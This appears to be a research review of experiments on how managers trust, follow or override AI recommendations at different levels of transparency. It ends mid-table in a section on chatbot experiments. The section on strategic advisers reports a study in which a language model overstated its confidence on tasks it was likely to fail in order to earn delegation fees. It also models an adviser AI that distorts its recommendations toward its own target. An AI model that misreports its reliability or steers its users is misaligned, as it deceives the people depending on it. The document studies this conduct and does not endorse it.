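# How managers trust, follow and override AI recommendations under different levels of transparency: the experimental evidence

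## Trust, reliance and levels of transparency: the terms and how they are measured

Many organisations now give their managers software that proposes a decision or an estimate, such as whom to interview, how much stock to order or which loan application to refuse. This output is a recommendation if a person may accept or reject it, and most organisations seem to keep a person in that role in hiring. In a survey that the researcher Kyra Wilson cites in University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they reject no applicant without human review. Researchers study when people follow a recommendation, when they depart from it, and whether they choose better once they know more about the system. These systems include statistical models that produce a single score and language models that can write several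 paragraphs of argument.

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 online participants play a hiring manager advised by an AI system. About six in ten reported some hiring experience. For example, participants might see a candidate who scored 1 out of 5 for education and 3 out of 5 for experience. The AI had the same two scores and a record of ten past hiring decisions, and it recommended against hiring. Three groups received the same recommendation with different amounts of explanation. One group saw only the words "Not Hire". A second group also read a paragraph about a past candidate with the same experience and a much better education score, whom the firm had turned down. The third group read that paragraph and two more, which said that the firm had hired a poorly educated candidate only when experience was at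 the maximum, and that this candidate resembled others it had declined.

Participants also had the ten past decisions, which included two candidates with identical scores, 3 for education and 2 for experience. The firm had hired one and declined the other, so a careful reader could have inferred that something besides those scores probably affected the decisions. The researchers had included a third score, for personality fit as judged in person, and gave it the largest weight in the formula that generated the outcomes. Participants saw this score in the second half of the experiment, but the AI never received it. Relevant facts that the manager has and the system lacks are called private information, and they are a large part of the case for letting a person make the final decision.

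### What the manager can be told

In this research, transparency is how much the decision-maker learns about the system. The table applies seven levels of transparency to the candidate above. The screen wording is invented, except in the last row, which condenses the text from the experiment.

| Level | What the hiring manager sees | What the manager can judge from it |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | "This recommendation comes from an AI system" | Whether the advice is a machine's or a colleague's |
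| Inputs used | "Based on education and experience scores" | What the system cannot have taken into account |
| Stated accuracy | "Correct in 80 of the last 100 cases" | How good the system is in general |
| Confidence in this case | "62% likely to be the right decision" | Whether this candidate is a clear case or a doubtful one |
| Explanation of one output | "The education score counted most against this candidate" | Whether the grounds make sense here |
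| Interpretable model | "Add the two scores; recommend hiring at 7 or above" | How the system would treat any candidate |
| Reasoning trace | Paragraphs comparing the candidate with past cases, ending in "do not hire" | Whether each step holds |

A black-box recommendation comes without reasons, though it may carry a label or an accuracy figure. The table orders the levels for convenience, and a higher level need not include the lower ones. For example, a manager can read three fluent paragraphs about a candidate without learning how often the system is right. A long argument about education and experience also won't reveal that a third factor is missing, but a single line listing the inputs would. Chen and colleagues therefore told every participant, before the second half, that the AI lacked the personality score. Any later difference between their groups could not come from ignorance about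 the inputs.

Explanations and interpretable models are easily confused. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes local explanations, which concern a single output, from global ones, which concern the whole model. Its experiment used local explanations, showing participants hotel reviews in which colour marked how strongly each word had pushed the model towards "fake" or "genuine". Such explanations can leave the model opaque, whereas a person can follow how an interpretable model gets from inputs to output and could work out its next recommendation in advance. Local explanations also have their own kind of error. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental papers, notes that the explanation can be wrong when the recommendation is right, and the reverse.

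A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a language model produces before its answer. Chen and colleagues distinguish traces, which developers use because they improve the answers, from explanations, which exist to inform a reader. They also expect a trace to contain signs of doubt and inconsistency that might put a reader on guard. In their experiment, the original trace from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was too long to show, so the researchers had it rewritten. For the long version, the prompt specified three alternative reasons supporting the final decision, told in the first person as if the writer were still working things out. A rewrite that follows these instructions will tend to lose the signs of doubt. The result resembles the condensed reasoning that commercial chat products display, as intended, but it is somewhere between a trace and a written rationale.

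All seven levels concern what the manager knows about the AI. A separate kind of transparency concerns whether colleagues, superiors or job applicants can see that the manager used an AI, which can affect the manager's reputation.

### Trust, reliance and their failures

Trust is an attitude, the belief that one can depend on the system. Schemmer and colleagues take this definition from a 2004 paper by Lee and See, as does *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025). Lee and See add that trust matters only where the person faces uncertainty and has something to lose. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to rate four statements, including "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy," on a seven-point scale.

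Reliance is the act of following a recommendation, however much or little the person says they trust it. A manager with two hundred applications to review in one afternoon may follow ranking software they think little of, and a manager who thinks well of the software may still reject its advice on a candidate they have met. Trust and reliance are only loosely related. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' stated reliance on an AI and their tendency to follow it. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found that even people who thought little of an AI's hiring recommendations could take on its biases.

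Authors do not distinguish "trust" from "reliance", so readers have to work out which one a study measured. Chen and colleagues, for example, use "trust" for the share of final decisions that agreed with the AI. This measures reliance, but only roughly, because it includes decisions the participants would have made anyway.

An override is a final decision that departs from the recommendation. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out that, to add anything to a system, a person has to follow its recommendations if and only if they are right. If a hiring manager interviews a candidate, hires them against the system's advice and gets a good employee, the override was productive because it corrected a wrong recommendation. If the interview gave the manager a false impression, the override made the decision worse. Outside the laboratory, it can be hard to tell which happened, since a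 firm seldom finds out how a rejected candidate would have performed. This is one reason so many experiments use artificial tasks with a known answer.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system instead of checking, even when the system is wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, as when a manager rejects a qualified applicant because the software recommended it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system gave no warning, as when the software does not flag an expired professional licence and the manager never checks it.

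The same tool can produce both omission and commission errors. In 2017 *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reported an experiment in which 120 medical students in their last two years of study prescribed drugs with a simulated alert system. Faulty support raised omission errors by between a quarter and a third compared with no support, depending on the difficulty of the task. Commission errors, in which students accepted false alerts, were 52% to 66%. These figures come from an older kind of software, but the distinction still matters for current systems because researchers who count only the wrong recommendations people follow will miss every omission error.

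Following a wrong recommendation does not by itself prove automation bias, because a manager may check everything and still get it wrong. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) therefore recorded how thoroughly participants inspected applicants' details on a personnel-selection dashboard, and found that those who checked more also chose more suitable applicants. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) distinguishes weak automation bias, in which a person does not consult readily available contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which the person knows of the evidence but follows the system anyway. Requiring people to look at the evidence might correct the weak form but would do little about the strong one.

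Algorithm aversion is giving an algorithm's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants, or less than the same advice would get from a human. Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people making personnel decisions seemed to prefer recommendations from other HR professionals to those of an AI system. Algorithm appreciation is giving advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm. For example, a manager might adjust further towards a sales forecast labelled "statistical model" than towards the identical forecast under a colleague's name.

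### Weight of advice

Where the decision is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice. The person makes a first estimate, sees the advice, and then gives a final estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a manager expects to sell 100 units next month, an AI forecasts 140, and the manager settles on 120. The weight of advice is (120 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 0.5, meaning the manager moved halfway toward the AI's forecast. A weight of 0 means the manager kept the original estimate, and 1 means the manager adopted the AI's forecast.

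*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) interprets the weight on advice as a measure of how precise people believe the advice is, relative to their own first guess. If they average the two according to believed precision, a weight w implies that they consider the advice w / (1 − w) times as precise as their guess. A weight of 0.5 means they consider the two equally precise, and 0.75 means they consider the AI three times as precise. Full adoption would imply that they consider their own estimate worthless by comparison.

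An experiment can find both algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation in the same person. Suppose the forecasting system is three times as precise as the manager and their errors are independent, so that its accuracy warrants a weight of 0.75. The manager gives its forecast a weight of 0.6, but gives an identical forecast from a colleague only 0.4. This is algorithm appreciation if researchers compare the system with the colleague, and algorithm aversion if they compare the manager's weight with the one accuracy warrants. Either label is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which comparison they made.

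The ratio is also undefined when the advice equals the first estimate and unstable when the two are close. For example, a first estimate of 100, advice of 102 and a final estimate of 110 give a ratio of 5. The ratio is negative when a person moves away from the advice. A mean of 0.5 can come from a group in which everyone moves halfway towards the advice or from one in which half the people ignore it and half copy it. Weight of advice measures only reliance, and whether a weight of 0.9 is desirable depends on how good the forecast was.

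### Following the right advice and resisting the wrong

For yes/no choices, appropriate reliance means following recommendations that are right and rejecting those that are wrong. The obvious way to measure it is to count how often people do each. Schemmer and colleagues object that this gives credit for coincidence, because a person who had already reached the AI's answer looks like someone who followed good advice. They ask for a decision before the recommendation appears and another one after it, and then count only the cases in which the first decision and the recommendation differ. This yields two shares:

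- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI right, the share in which the person switches to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI wrong, the share in which the person holds to the right answer.

Suppose a manager judges 40 candidates. On 10 of them the manager is wrong at first and the AI is right, and the manager switches on 4, which gives a relative AI reliance of 0.4. On 8 others the manager is right and the AI is wrong, and the manager stands firm on 6, which gives a relative self-reliance of 0.75. On the remaining 22 they agree from the start, correctly on 16 and incorrectly on 6, and the manager changes nothing. By the simple count, the manager followed 20 of the AI's 26 correct recommendations, or 77%, but this overstates how well the manager used the advice, because 16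 of those 20 matched the manager's own first judgment. The manager's final accuracy is 26 out of 40, up from 24 without help and the same as the AI alone. Schemmer and colleagues would not call this appropriate reliance, because they reserve the term for cases where the person and the system together outperform either one alone.

Their own experiment had 200 online participants, who judged 16 hotel reviews each. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half. Participants who had been wrong switched to correct advice 29.6% of the time with a bare recommendation and 38.9% of the time with the coloured words, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Resistance to wrong advice barely differed (71.9% and 69.5%), and neither did the average trust score. Neither group did significantly better with the AI than alone. Because participants got only a little over half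 of the reviews right by themselves, each person's percentages are based on roughly four reviews, and a single changed answer moves an individual's score by about 25 points.

Reporting only one of the two shares can hide a harmful effect. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples made people more likely to switch to correct AI advice than explanations that only listed features, but less able to resist wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. Combining the two shares into one score can also mislead, because when a system is right more often than wrong, anything that makes people follow it more will raise the score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but participants rejected wrong advice about as often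 with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%). The explanations did not measurably help participants tell good advice from bad.

Raees and Papangelis found no standard way to measure reliance. Of the 22 papers they reviewed, ten used the simple count, ten used the pair of shares, and two measured whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. In twenty, the participants were lay people or crowd workers. Twenty also had participants make a first decision before seeing the advice. The pair of shares can't be calculated without that first decision, which many workplaces don't require. A manager who opens a file with "reject" already at the top has no independent first answer to defend. Chen and colleagues chose the two-step procedure partly because it rules out some common causes of automation bias, so such experiments may well understate how much of that bias occurs in an office.

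### The EU AI Act

European law turns several of these terms into obligations for high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Employment* guidance, these include tools that rank job candidates, even if recruiters are free to override the output. The European Commission's *Article 13* text requires such systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations using them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to come with instructions that state their accuracy. The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires oversight by people who can disregard or reverse the output and who remain aware of automation bias, which the article explicitly mentions. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the article for making the provider responsible for enabling that awareness, when design and context also cause the bias. These rules do not apply yet. An amendment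 in force since 27 July 2026 moved the date for employment systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

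## What theory predicts when a manager can override an AI

Suppose an AI recommends "hire" or "do not hire" for 100 candidates and is right about 80 of them. A manager who always follows it makes 80 right decisions. Because there are only two options, each override either corrects a mistake or creates one. A manager who overrides 20 recommendations, 12 of which are wrong, corrects 12 mistakes and creates 8, ending with 80 + 12 − 8 = 84 right decisions.

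Now suppose the firm adds an explanation to each recommendation. If the manager then overrides 10 times, 5 of them on wrong recommendations, the share of recommendations followed rises from 80% to 90%, but the result falls to 80 + 5 − 5 = 80. If the manager instead overrides 12 times, 10 of them on wrong recommendations, the share followed rises to 88% and the result improves to 80 + 10 − 2 = 88. Because the share followed rises in both cases, it can't be used alone to judge whether decisions have improved.

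### When overriding pays

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in general, a person improves on the AI only if more of their overrides fall on wrong recommendations than on right ones. This is hard because wrong recommendations are less common. In the example they make up 20% of the total, so a manager who overrides 20 candidates at random will change about 4 wrong recommendations and 16 right ones, and end with 68 right decisions instead of the AI's 80. To break even, half the overrides must fall on wrong recommendations, which is two and a half times the rate expected by chance, or ten times if the AI is right 95% of the time.

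The number of overrides that can improve results is also limited. The AI in the example makes 20 mistakes, so a manager who overrides it more than 40 times will do worse than the AI even after correcting all of them. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the limit is 20 overrides.

When a manager makes only a few decisions, luck can hide whether the overrides reflect good judgment. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if seven of ten recommendations are right, a person who overrides three at random still has an 18% chance of beating the AI. A firm that judges a manager's use of discretion by a handful of overrides may be rewarding luck.

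The rule counts all mistakes as equally bad, which they often aren't. If a default costs a bank nine times what a good loan earns, refusing loans that the AI would approve saves the bank money whenever more than one in ten of those loans would have defaulted.

Final accuracy can also be misleading. Schoeffer and colleagues describe two hypothetical explanations that each raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. With the first, people follow only 30% of recommendations, down from 50%, but accuracy rises because they become much better at choosing which to follow. With the second, they follow 90%, and every override they still make is a mistake. Accuracy rises in that case only because they follow the AI more often and it is more accurate than they are.

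The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* provides data for this calculation. Its 240 online participants judged prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. They overrode it in 30.5% of trials, made up of 9.7% in which the AI was wrong and 20.8% in which it was right. Their final decisions were right 63.9% of the time, 11 points less than if they had never overridden it. The group that saw the most information (separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, each with a written explanation) scored 66.9%, against 61.8% for the group that saw only the final recommendation. It scored higher because it overrode the AI less often, even though it caught fewer of the AI's errors (35.4% against 43.8%).

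### Six accounts of what transparency does

Researchers have proposed several explanations for how knowing more about an AI system could change what a manager does. These explanations predict different patterns of overrides, at least in their simplest forms.

| Effect on managers | Overrides of wrong recommendations | Overrides of right recommendations | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| They find errors and see where their private information matters | More | Fewer | The gain is largest in cases where they know something the system lacks |
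| They can check more cheaply | More | Fewer or unchanged | The effect grows with the difficulty of the task and the stakes |
| They find the recommendation more persuasive because reasons are present or read well | Fewer | Fewer | An empty explanation works about as well as a real one |
| They think they understand the system better than they do | Little change | More | Their confidence rises, but they predict the system's next output badly |
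| They feel less responsible for the outcome | Fewer | Fewer | The effect shrinks if they must justify the decision in their own words |
| They learn something they would prefer not to know | More, if the fact bears on the case | More, if they object to the system's grounds | Those with money at stake leave optional explanations unopened |

Most explanation tools are meant to help managers find the AI's errors. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove that an explanation adds no information for an ideal reasoner, who has all the details of a case and the AI's prediction and knows how these relate to outcomes. This is because the software computes the explanation from the same details and prediction. The explanation can still help a real manager, who may overlook a detail or misjudge its importance. It may also be informative about inputs the manager never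 saw, since the proof assumes the manager has all the details.

A manager with private information can use an explanation to judge whether that information is a reason to override the AI. Suppose an AI labels a loan applicant "high risk", and the loan officer knows that the applicant spent a two-year employment gap earning a professional certificate. The officer has good reason to discount the label if the gap drove it, but the certificate is no reason to override if something else did. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) models this idea with an algorithm that points out the key facts of a case and leaves the person to combine them with what they know. Without such help, people often combine an algorithm's output with their own knowledge badly. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people relied too much on an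 algorithm when their own information was more valuable, and too little when it was less valuable.

However, people may not see the value of such an explanation. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) presented participants with the employment-gap case and asked what they would pay to learn whether the gap had caused the label. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, their offers fell by 25.6% after they heard about the certificate, even though the certificate should have made the explanation more valuable. Offers rose, by 23.7%, only when the researcher explained the logic to them.

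*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations reduce overreliance when they make the AI's answer easier to check. It treats reliance as a choice between doing the task alone, verifying the AI's answer and simply accepting it. If an explanation takes as long to check as the task takes to do, people have no reason to stop accepting the answer. In the experiments, 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI. On easy mazes they accepted wrong answers equally often with and without explanations, but on harder ones they accepted fewer with explanations. They also accepted fewer when the explanation was easier to follow or a correct answer paid more. Answers are unusually easy to check in a maze, though, because anyone can trace a path and see whether it reaches the exit. A manager who is hiring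 can't check how a candidate will perform over the next two years, so a clear account of why the AI prefers one candidate may not make the preference any easier to verify.

Managers may find an explanation persuasive even when they cannot verify it. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes research by Langer and colleagues on "placebic" explanations, which have the form of a reason but no content. An empty explanation could satisfy people, although they noticed when there was no explanation at all. Good prose may have a similar effect. *Inside the echo chamber* (2024) summarises processing fluency theory, according to which people judge information more favourably when it is easy to digest. This matters for language models because they write fluently even when they are wrong.

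The used-car experiment fits this account. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its photograph and specification assessments agreed, so agreement was no evidence that a recommendation was correct. But when participants could see that the assessments agreed, they followed correct recommendations more often (80.0%, up from 70.8%) and overrode wrong ones less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). Seeing them disagree changed neither rate. Participants may have treated the assessments as two independent opinions, although both came from the same model.

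An illusion of understanding could instead lead managers to override the AI. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts Rozenblit and Keil's finding that people believe they know how a bicycle or a zip works until someone asks them to explain it in detail. It also cites a study by Chromik and colleagues in which users felt they understood an AI after reading its explanations but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases. A manager with this illusion might see that the AI gave little weight to experience, decide that this was a flaw, and override a sound recommendation. However, *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) links the illusion to excessive reliance on an AI's output as well as to unjustified dismissal of it. The prediction in the table therefore requires the further assumption that managers who feel they understand a system also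 feel qualified to fix it.

Responsibility could affect whether a manager overrides the AI even if the manager's beliefs about the candidate stay the same. A manager who follows an AI's recommendation to reject someone can show a superior its written rationale if the decision turns out badly, which makes following safer than overriding. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention that people who rely too much on an AI can be seen as giving up accountability to it, but their experiments varied effort and pay, not responsibility. The effect could also reverse, because a manager who has read a bad rationale would find it harder to blame the AI for the decision.

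That discomfort leads to the last account, in which people avoid knowledge that would oblige them to act. It comes from experiments with the dictator game, in which one person divides money between themselves and someone else. Kuang, Dana and Weber, in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, found that people were less generous when they could remain uncertain about how their choice affected the other person. In a comment on that work, also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed in a double-blind experiment that people used a free button to stay ignorant and then behaved less fairly.

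Chan tested the same idea with AI. Participants acted as loan officers and divided a real $10,000 loan between two borrowers. They could see an AI's risk prediction and, in many conditions, an explanation of it. The Institute reports that about 80% chose to see the prediction but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more eager than others to see the prediction and more likely to skip the explanation, especially if they knew it might involve race or gender. This difference almost disappeared when Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones.

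When explanations revealed that the AI had penalised women or non-White borrowers, participants became more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. These overrides were mistakes by the lender's measure, but a participant who objected to the penalty would call them correct. The 100-case calculation therefore requires first defining a correct decision.

### An adviser that invests in being trusted

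Unlike the earlier models, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* gives the adviser a goal of its own. The adviser, which could be a company's AI system or a human expert, tries to bring the manager's final estimate to a target. That target may be the truth or whatever suits the institution. The manager also consults a personal AI, such as ChatGPT, with probability p. The adviser knows p, the manager's starting estimate and the weight the manager gives each source, and it can predict the personal AI's answer by asking the same tool.

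The manager's final estimate is a weighted average. If the manager's own starting estimate has a weight of 1, the adviser's recommendation a weight of a and the personal AI's answer a weight of b, then:

- without the personal AI: estimate = (own + a × adviser) / (1 + a)
- with the personal AI: estimate = (own + a × adviser + b × personal AI) / (1 + a + b)

In the part of the model about trust, the adviser always recommends its target. It can pay a fixed cost, for example for a certificate or an explanation feature, to raise a to a higher level. The adviser's loss is the squared distance between the final estimate and the target, and it invests if the expected fall in this loss is at least as large as the cost:

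cost ≤ (1 − p) × fall without the personal AI + p × fall with it

Suppose the manager expects to sell 100 units, the adviser's target is 140, and the investment raises the adviser's weight from 1 to 3. The personal AI has a weight of 2.

| Personal AI's forecast | Final estimate before investment | Final estimate after investment | Fall in the adviser's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not consulted | 120 | 130 | 300 |
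| 140 | 130 | 133 | 56 |
| 100 | 110 | 120 | 500 |

If managers never consult a personal AI, the adviser will pay up to 300 for the extra trust. If they consult it half the time, the adviser will pay up to 178 when the personal AI forecasts 140 and up to 400 when it forecasts 100. The model's main result about trust is that wider use of personal AI weakens the adviser's incentive to invest in trust when the AI already moves managers close enough to the adviser's target, and strengthens it otherwise.

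The adviser in this calculation may increase the weight the manager gives its recommendation even if the recommendation is inaccurate. If the adviser's target is a larger order than the firm needs, the manager is worse off for trusting it. The harm may be greater if the adviser can also distort its recommendation. For example, when a personal AI forecasts 100 and the manager consults it half the time, the adviser's best recommendation at its original weight is 196, which is meant to bring the manager's estimate close to 140. The manager in the model treats 196 as an honest but noisy observation and does not consider the adviser's goal.

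*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a more suspicious user, who knows that the AI may be dishonest and updates her opinion of it after each result she sees. The AI reports its confidence before she decides whether to delegate a task, and it earns a fee whenever she does. Honest reporting still cannot last, because a user who believed every report would blame a failure after a confident report on bad luck, and the AI could then exaggerate without harming its reputation. When a language model was given the AI's role and its true chance of success on each task, it reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it was likely to fail. By the paper's calculation, this behaviour destroys 68% of the gains from delegation, and even a fully sophisticated user could recover less than a third of the loss, because the reports no longer contain the information she needs.

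### What the models leave open

Theory can put an upper limit on how much an explanation might improve decisions. Guo and colleagues use hospital records to calculate this limit for a physician deciding on a biopsy. Perfect use of the patient's data would raise the decision score by about 0.12, or roughly a quarter, over a policy that ignored the data. The limit is the same for every type of explanation, and it doesn't show how much of that gain physicians would achieve with any of them. Researchers can measure that only by giving explanations to some people and not to others.

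The same is true of the six mechanisms, several of which could operate at once and cancel each other out. Managers might follow more recommendations because they find the system persuasive or because they feel less responsible, and they might override more because they find real errors or because they wrongly believe they understand the system. An experiment can separate these explanations only if the researchers know which recommendations were wrong. It helps if they also include an empty explanation for comparison and give participants private information in only some cases.

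## Laboratory experiments on the "AI" label, visible errors and wrong advice

At the lowest level of transparency, managers know only that a recommendation came from a machine. Early experiments at this level seemed to contradict each other, with people avoiding algorithms in some and preferring them to human advisers in others. In more recent experiments with chatbots, people accepted most of the wrong answers they were given. Most participants in these experiments were students or online workers, not managers, so the results need to be checked against evidence such as executives' forecasts with ChatGPT and records of real overrides.

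### Aversion after visible errors

In the first of five experiments in *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had 361 people at a university laboratory play an MBA admissions officer. Participants read facts about a past applicant, such as test scores and interview quality, and forecast how well that person had done, as a percentile of the class. They also learned that the admissions office had a sophisticated statistical model that used the same facts.

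One group first saw the model's forecasts for 15 applicants next to the true results. A second group made 15 forecasts and saw how accurate they were, a third saw both records, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose either the model's forecasts or their own to determine their pay for all of the next ten applicants, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

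On the paid forecasts, the model missed by 22 percentiles on average and the participants by 27, so choosing the model would have earned them $1.78 instead of $1.38. But people who had seen the model's record, including its errors, were less likely to choose it than people who had not. This was true even of the group that saw both the model's and the human's records, although 83% of such participants across the five experiments had seen the model beat the human. When the researchers counted only that 83%, the difference remained significant in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison.

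Participants forgave their own mistakes more easily than the model's. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among those who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's. Average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 among those who had seen none and 2.47 among those who had seen their own, a difference that could be due to chance. Most participants who were equally confident in the model and in themselves still bet on themselves.

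The aversion also appeared when the model's advantage was much larger. In an online experiment, 1,036 people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, and their average error was nearly twice the model's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were again less likely to choose it. Disclosing a system's record can therefore reduce reliance on it even when the record is good, at least if people see each error.

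### Appreciation when the errors are hidden

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, varied only the stated source of the advice. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them an estimate of 163 pounds (he weighed 164), and let them guess again. Some participants read that an algorithm had calculated the estimate, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm only averaged earlier guesses.

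The average weight of advice was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human label. The difference was similar when 215 people forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 and 0.21) and when 286 people predicted how much one stranger would like another (0.38 and 0.26). In a further experiment, participants could choose their adviser, and 39 of 52 chose the algorithm. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the experiment about strangers, and on average the researchers wrongly predicted that people would give the human advice more weight.

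Even so, participants gave the algorithm too little weight. The average of several hundred guesses is usually much more accurate than one person's guess, so they should have given it a weight well above 0.5. By that standard, they also showed algorithm aversion.

### Why the two results are compatible

The experiments differed in several ways besides their results.

| | Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) | Logg and colleagues, main experiments |
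|---|---|---|
| What people saw of the algorithm's record | 10 to 15 forecasts with the true results, in the groups that showed aversion | Nothing |
| The alternative to the algorithm | The participant's own forecasts, or another participant's | The same number attributed to other people |
| Quality of the alternative | Worse than the algorithm | Identical |
| How people responded | Chose one source outright | Moved any distance from a first estimate |

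Visible errors explain much of the conflict. In the 2015 experiments, people turned against algorithms after watching them err, but later authors often cited this finding as a general dislike of algorithms. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants in those experiments who had seen no forecasts chose the model more often than the human.

People's attachment to their own judgment also affects how willing they are to rely on a model. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task with 403 people, without showing them any past performance. Half chose between the model's forecast and another participant's, and half between the model's and their own. The preference for the model was weaker among those who could choose their own forecast.

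Expertise had a similar effect in another experiment, where national-security professionals who make forecasts regularly gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. A manager deciding whether to follow an AI usually has an opinion, some experience and a memory of the system's past mistakes, all of which were associated with less reliance in these experiments. Participants who don't know the system's history and have no stake in the subject may therefore behave differently from that manager.

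People who want to keep their own judgment involved might accept an algorithm if they have a small say in the outcome. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016; journal publication 2018) tested this in three experiments. Participants again chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm, and were paid for accuracy. More of them chose the algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly. A tight limit on adjustments gives a manager some control while preventing large, harmful overrides. It also prevents large overrides that would be right, so it suits systems that are reliably better than their users but is a poor fit when users have important private information.

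### The word "AI" and a retailer's forecasts

The algorithms in these older experiments were simple statistical models and averages. In the *Journal of Operations Management* in 2026, McKinley, Brau and Aloysius compared sales forecasts disclosed as coming from "AI" with forecasts disclosed as coming from a traditional "model". They studied demand planning, in which staff forecast sales so that a firm knows how much to stock. Planners usually start from a software forecast and adjust it. They measured the size of the adjustment, so the results are evidence about reliance, not stated trust.

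In two laboratory experiments, the researchers varied whether forecasts came from an AI or a traditional model, and whether they were poor or improved over time. The source alone had no significant effect on people's adjustments to the forecasts. But people reacted more strongly to poor forecasts from an AI.

The field data were about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI-based one. Users made larger adjustments to the AI's forecasts overall, and they again reacted more strongly to poor performance when the system was an AI. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) add in a summary for practitioners, *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, that people lowered forecasts that were too high, raised those that were too low, and adjusted less as a system improved. They were therefore responding to the quality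 of the forecasts as well as to the label.

The stronger reaction to poor AI forecasts appeared in both settings, so it is a more secure finding than the larger overall adjustments, which appeared only at the retailer. The retailer's system changed along with its name, so staff may have adjusted more because the software was new to them, or because they noticed differences between its forecasts and the old ones.

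McKinley and colleagues argue that people react this way because they expect more from an AI than from an ordinary model and are more disappointed when it fails. These high expectations could also connect the two older findings, by producing appreciation before any error is visible and aversion afterwards.

Correcting an AI forecast more strongly helps only up to a point. Suppose the AI forecasts sales of 140 units and actual sales are 100. Cutting the forecast to 110 is more accurate than cutting it to 120, but cutting it to 50 is less accurate than leaving it at 140. Brau warns that a new AI system can disturb planning routines that a firm has tuned over years, making stock levels more volatile and leaving shelves empty more often. Aloysius advises planners to step in only when they have information the system lacks about a special event, such as a strike at a supplier.

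### Accepting wrong answers from a chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied people who accept a bad answer, the opposite mistake from that of forecasters who reject a good model. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people, some in a university laboratory and some online. Participants solved seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

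Participants with AI access could ask a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as often as they liked. The researchers had instructed it to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, but participants did not know this. The chatbot always added a short rationale, so participants had an explanation as well as a source label.

In the first experiment (359 participants), people with access to the chatbot consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. Access also raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who reported more trust in AI on a questionnaire were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers.

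The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without it. The table shows accuracy, which is a better measure, for the first and third experiments. The figures for right and wrong AI answers include puzzles on which participants did not open the chat.

| Puzzles solved correctly | No AI | AI had the right answer | AI had the wrong answer |
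|---|---|---|---|
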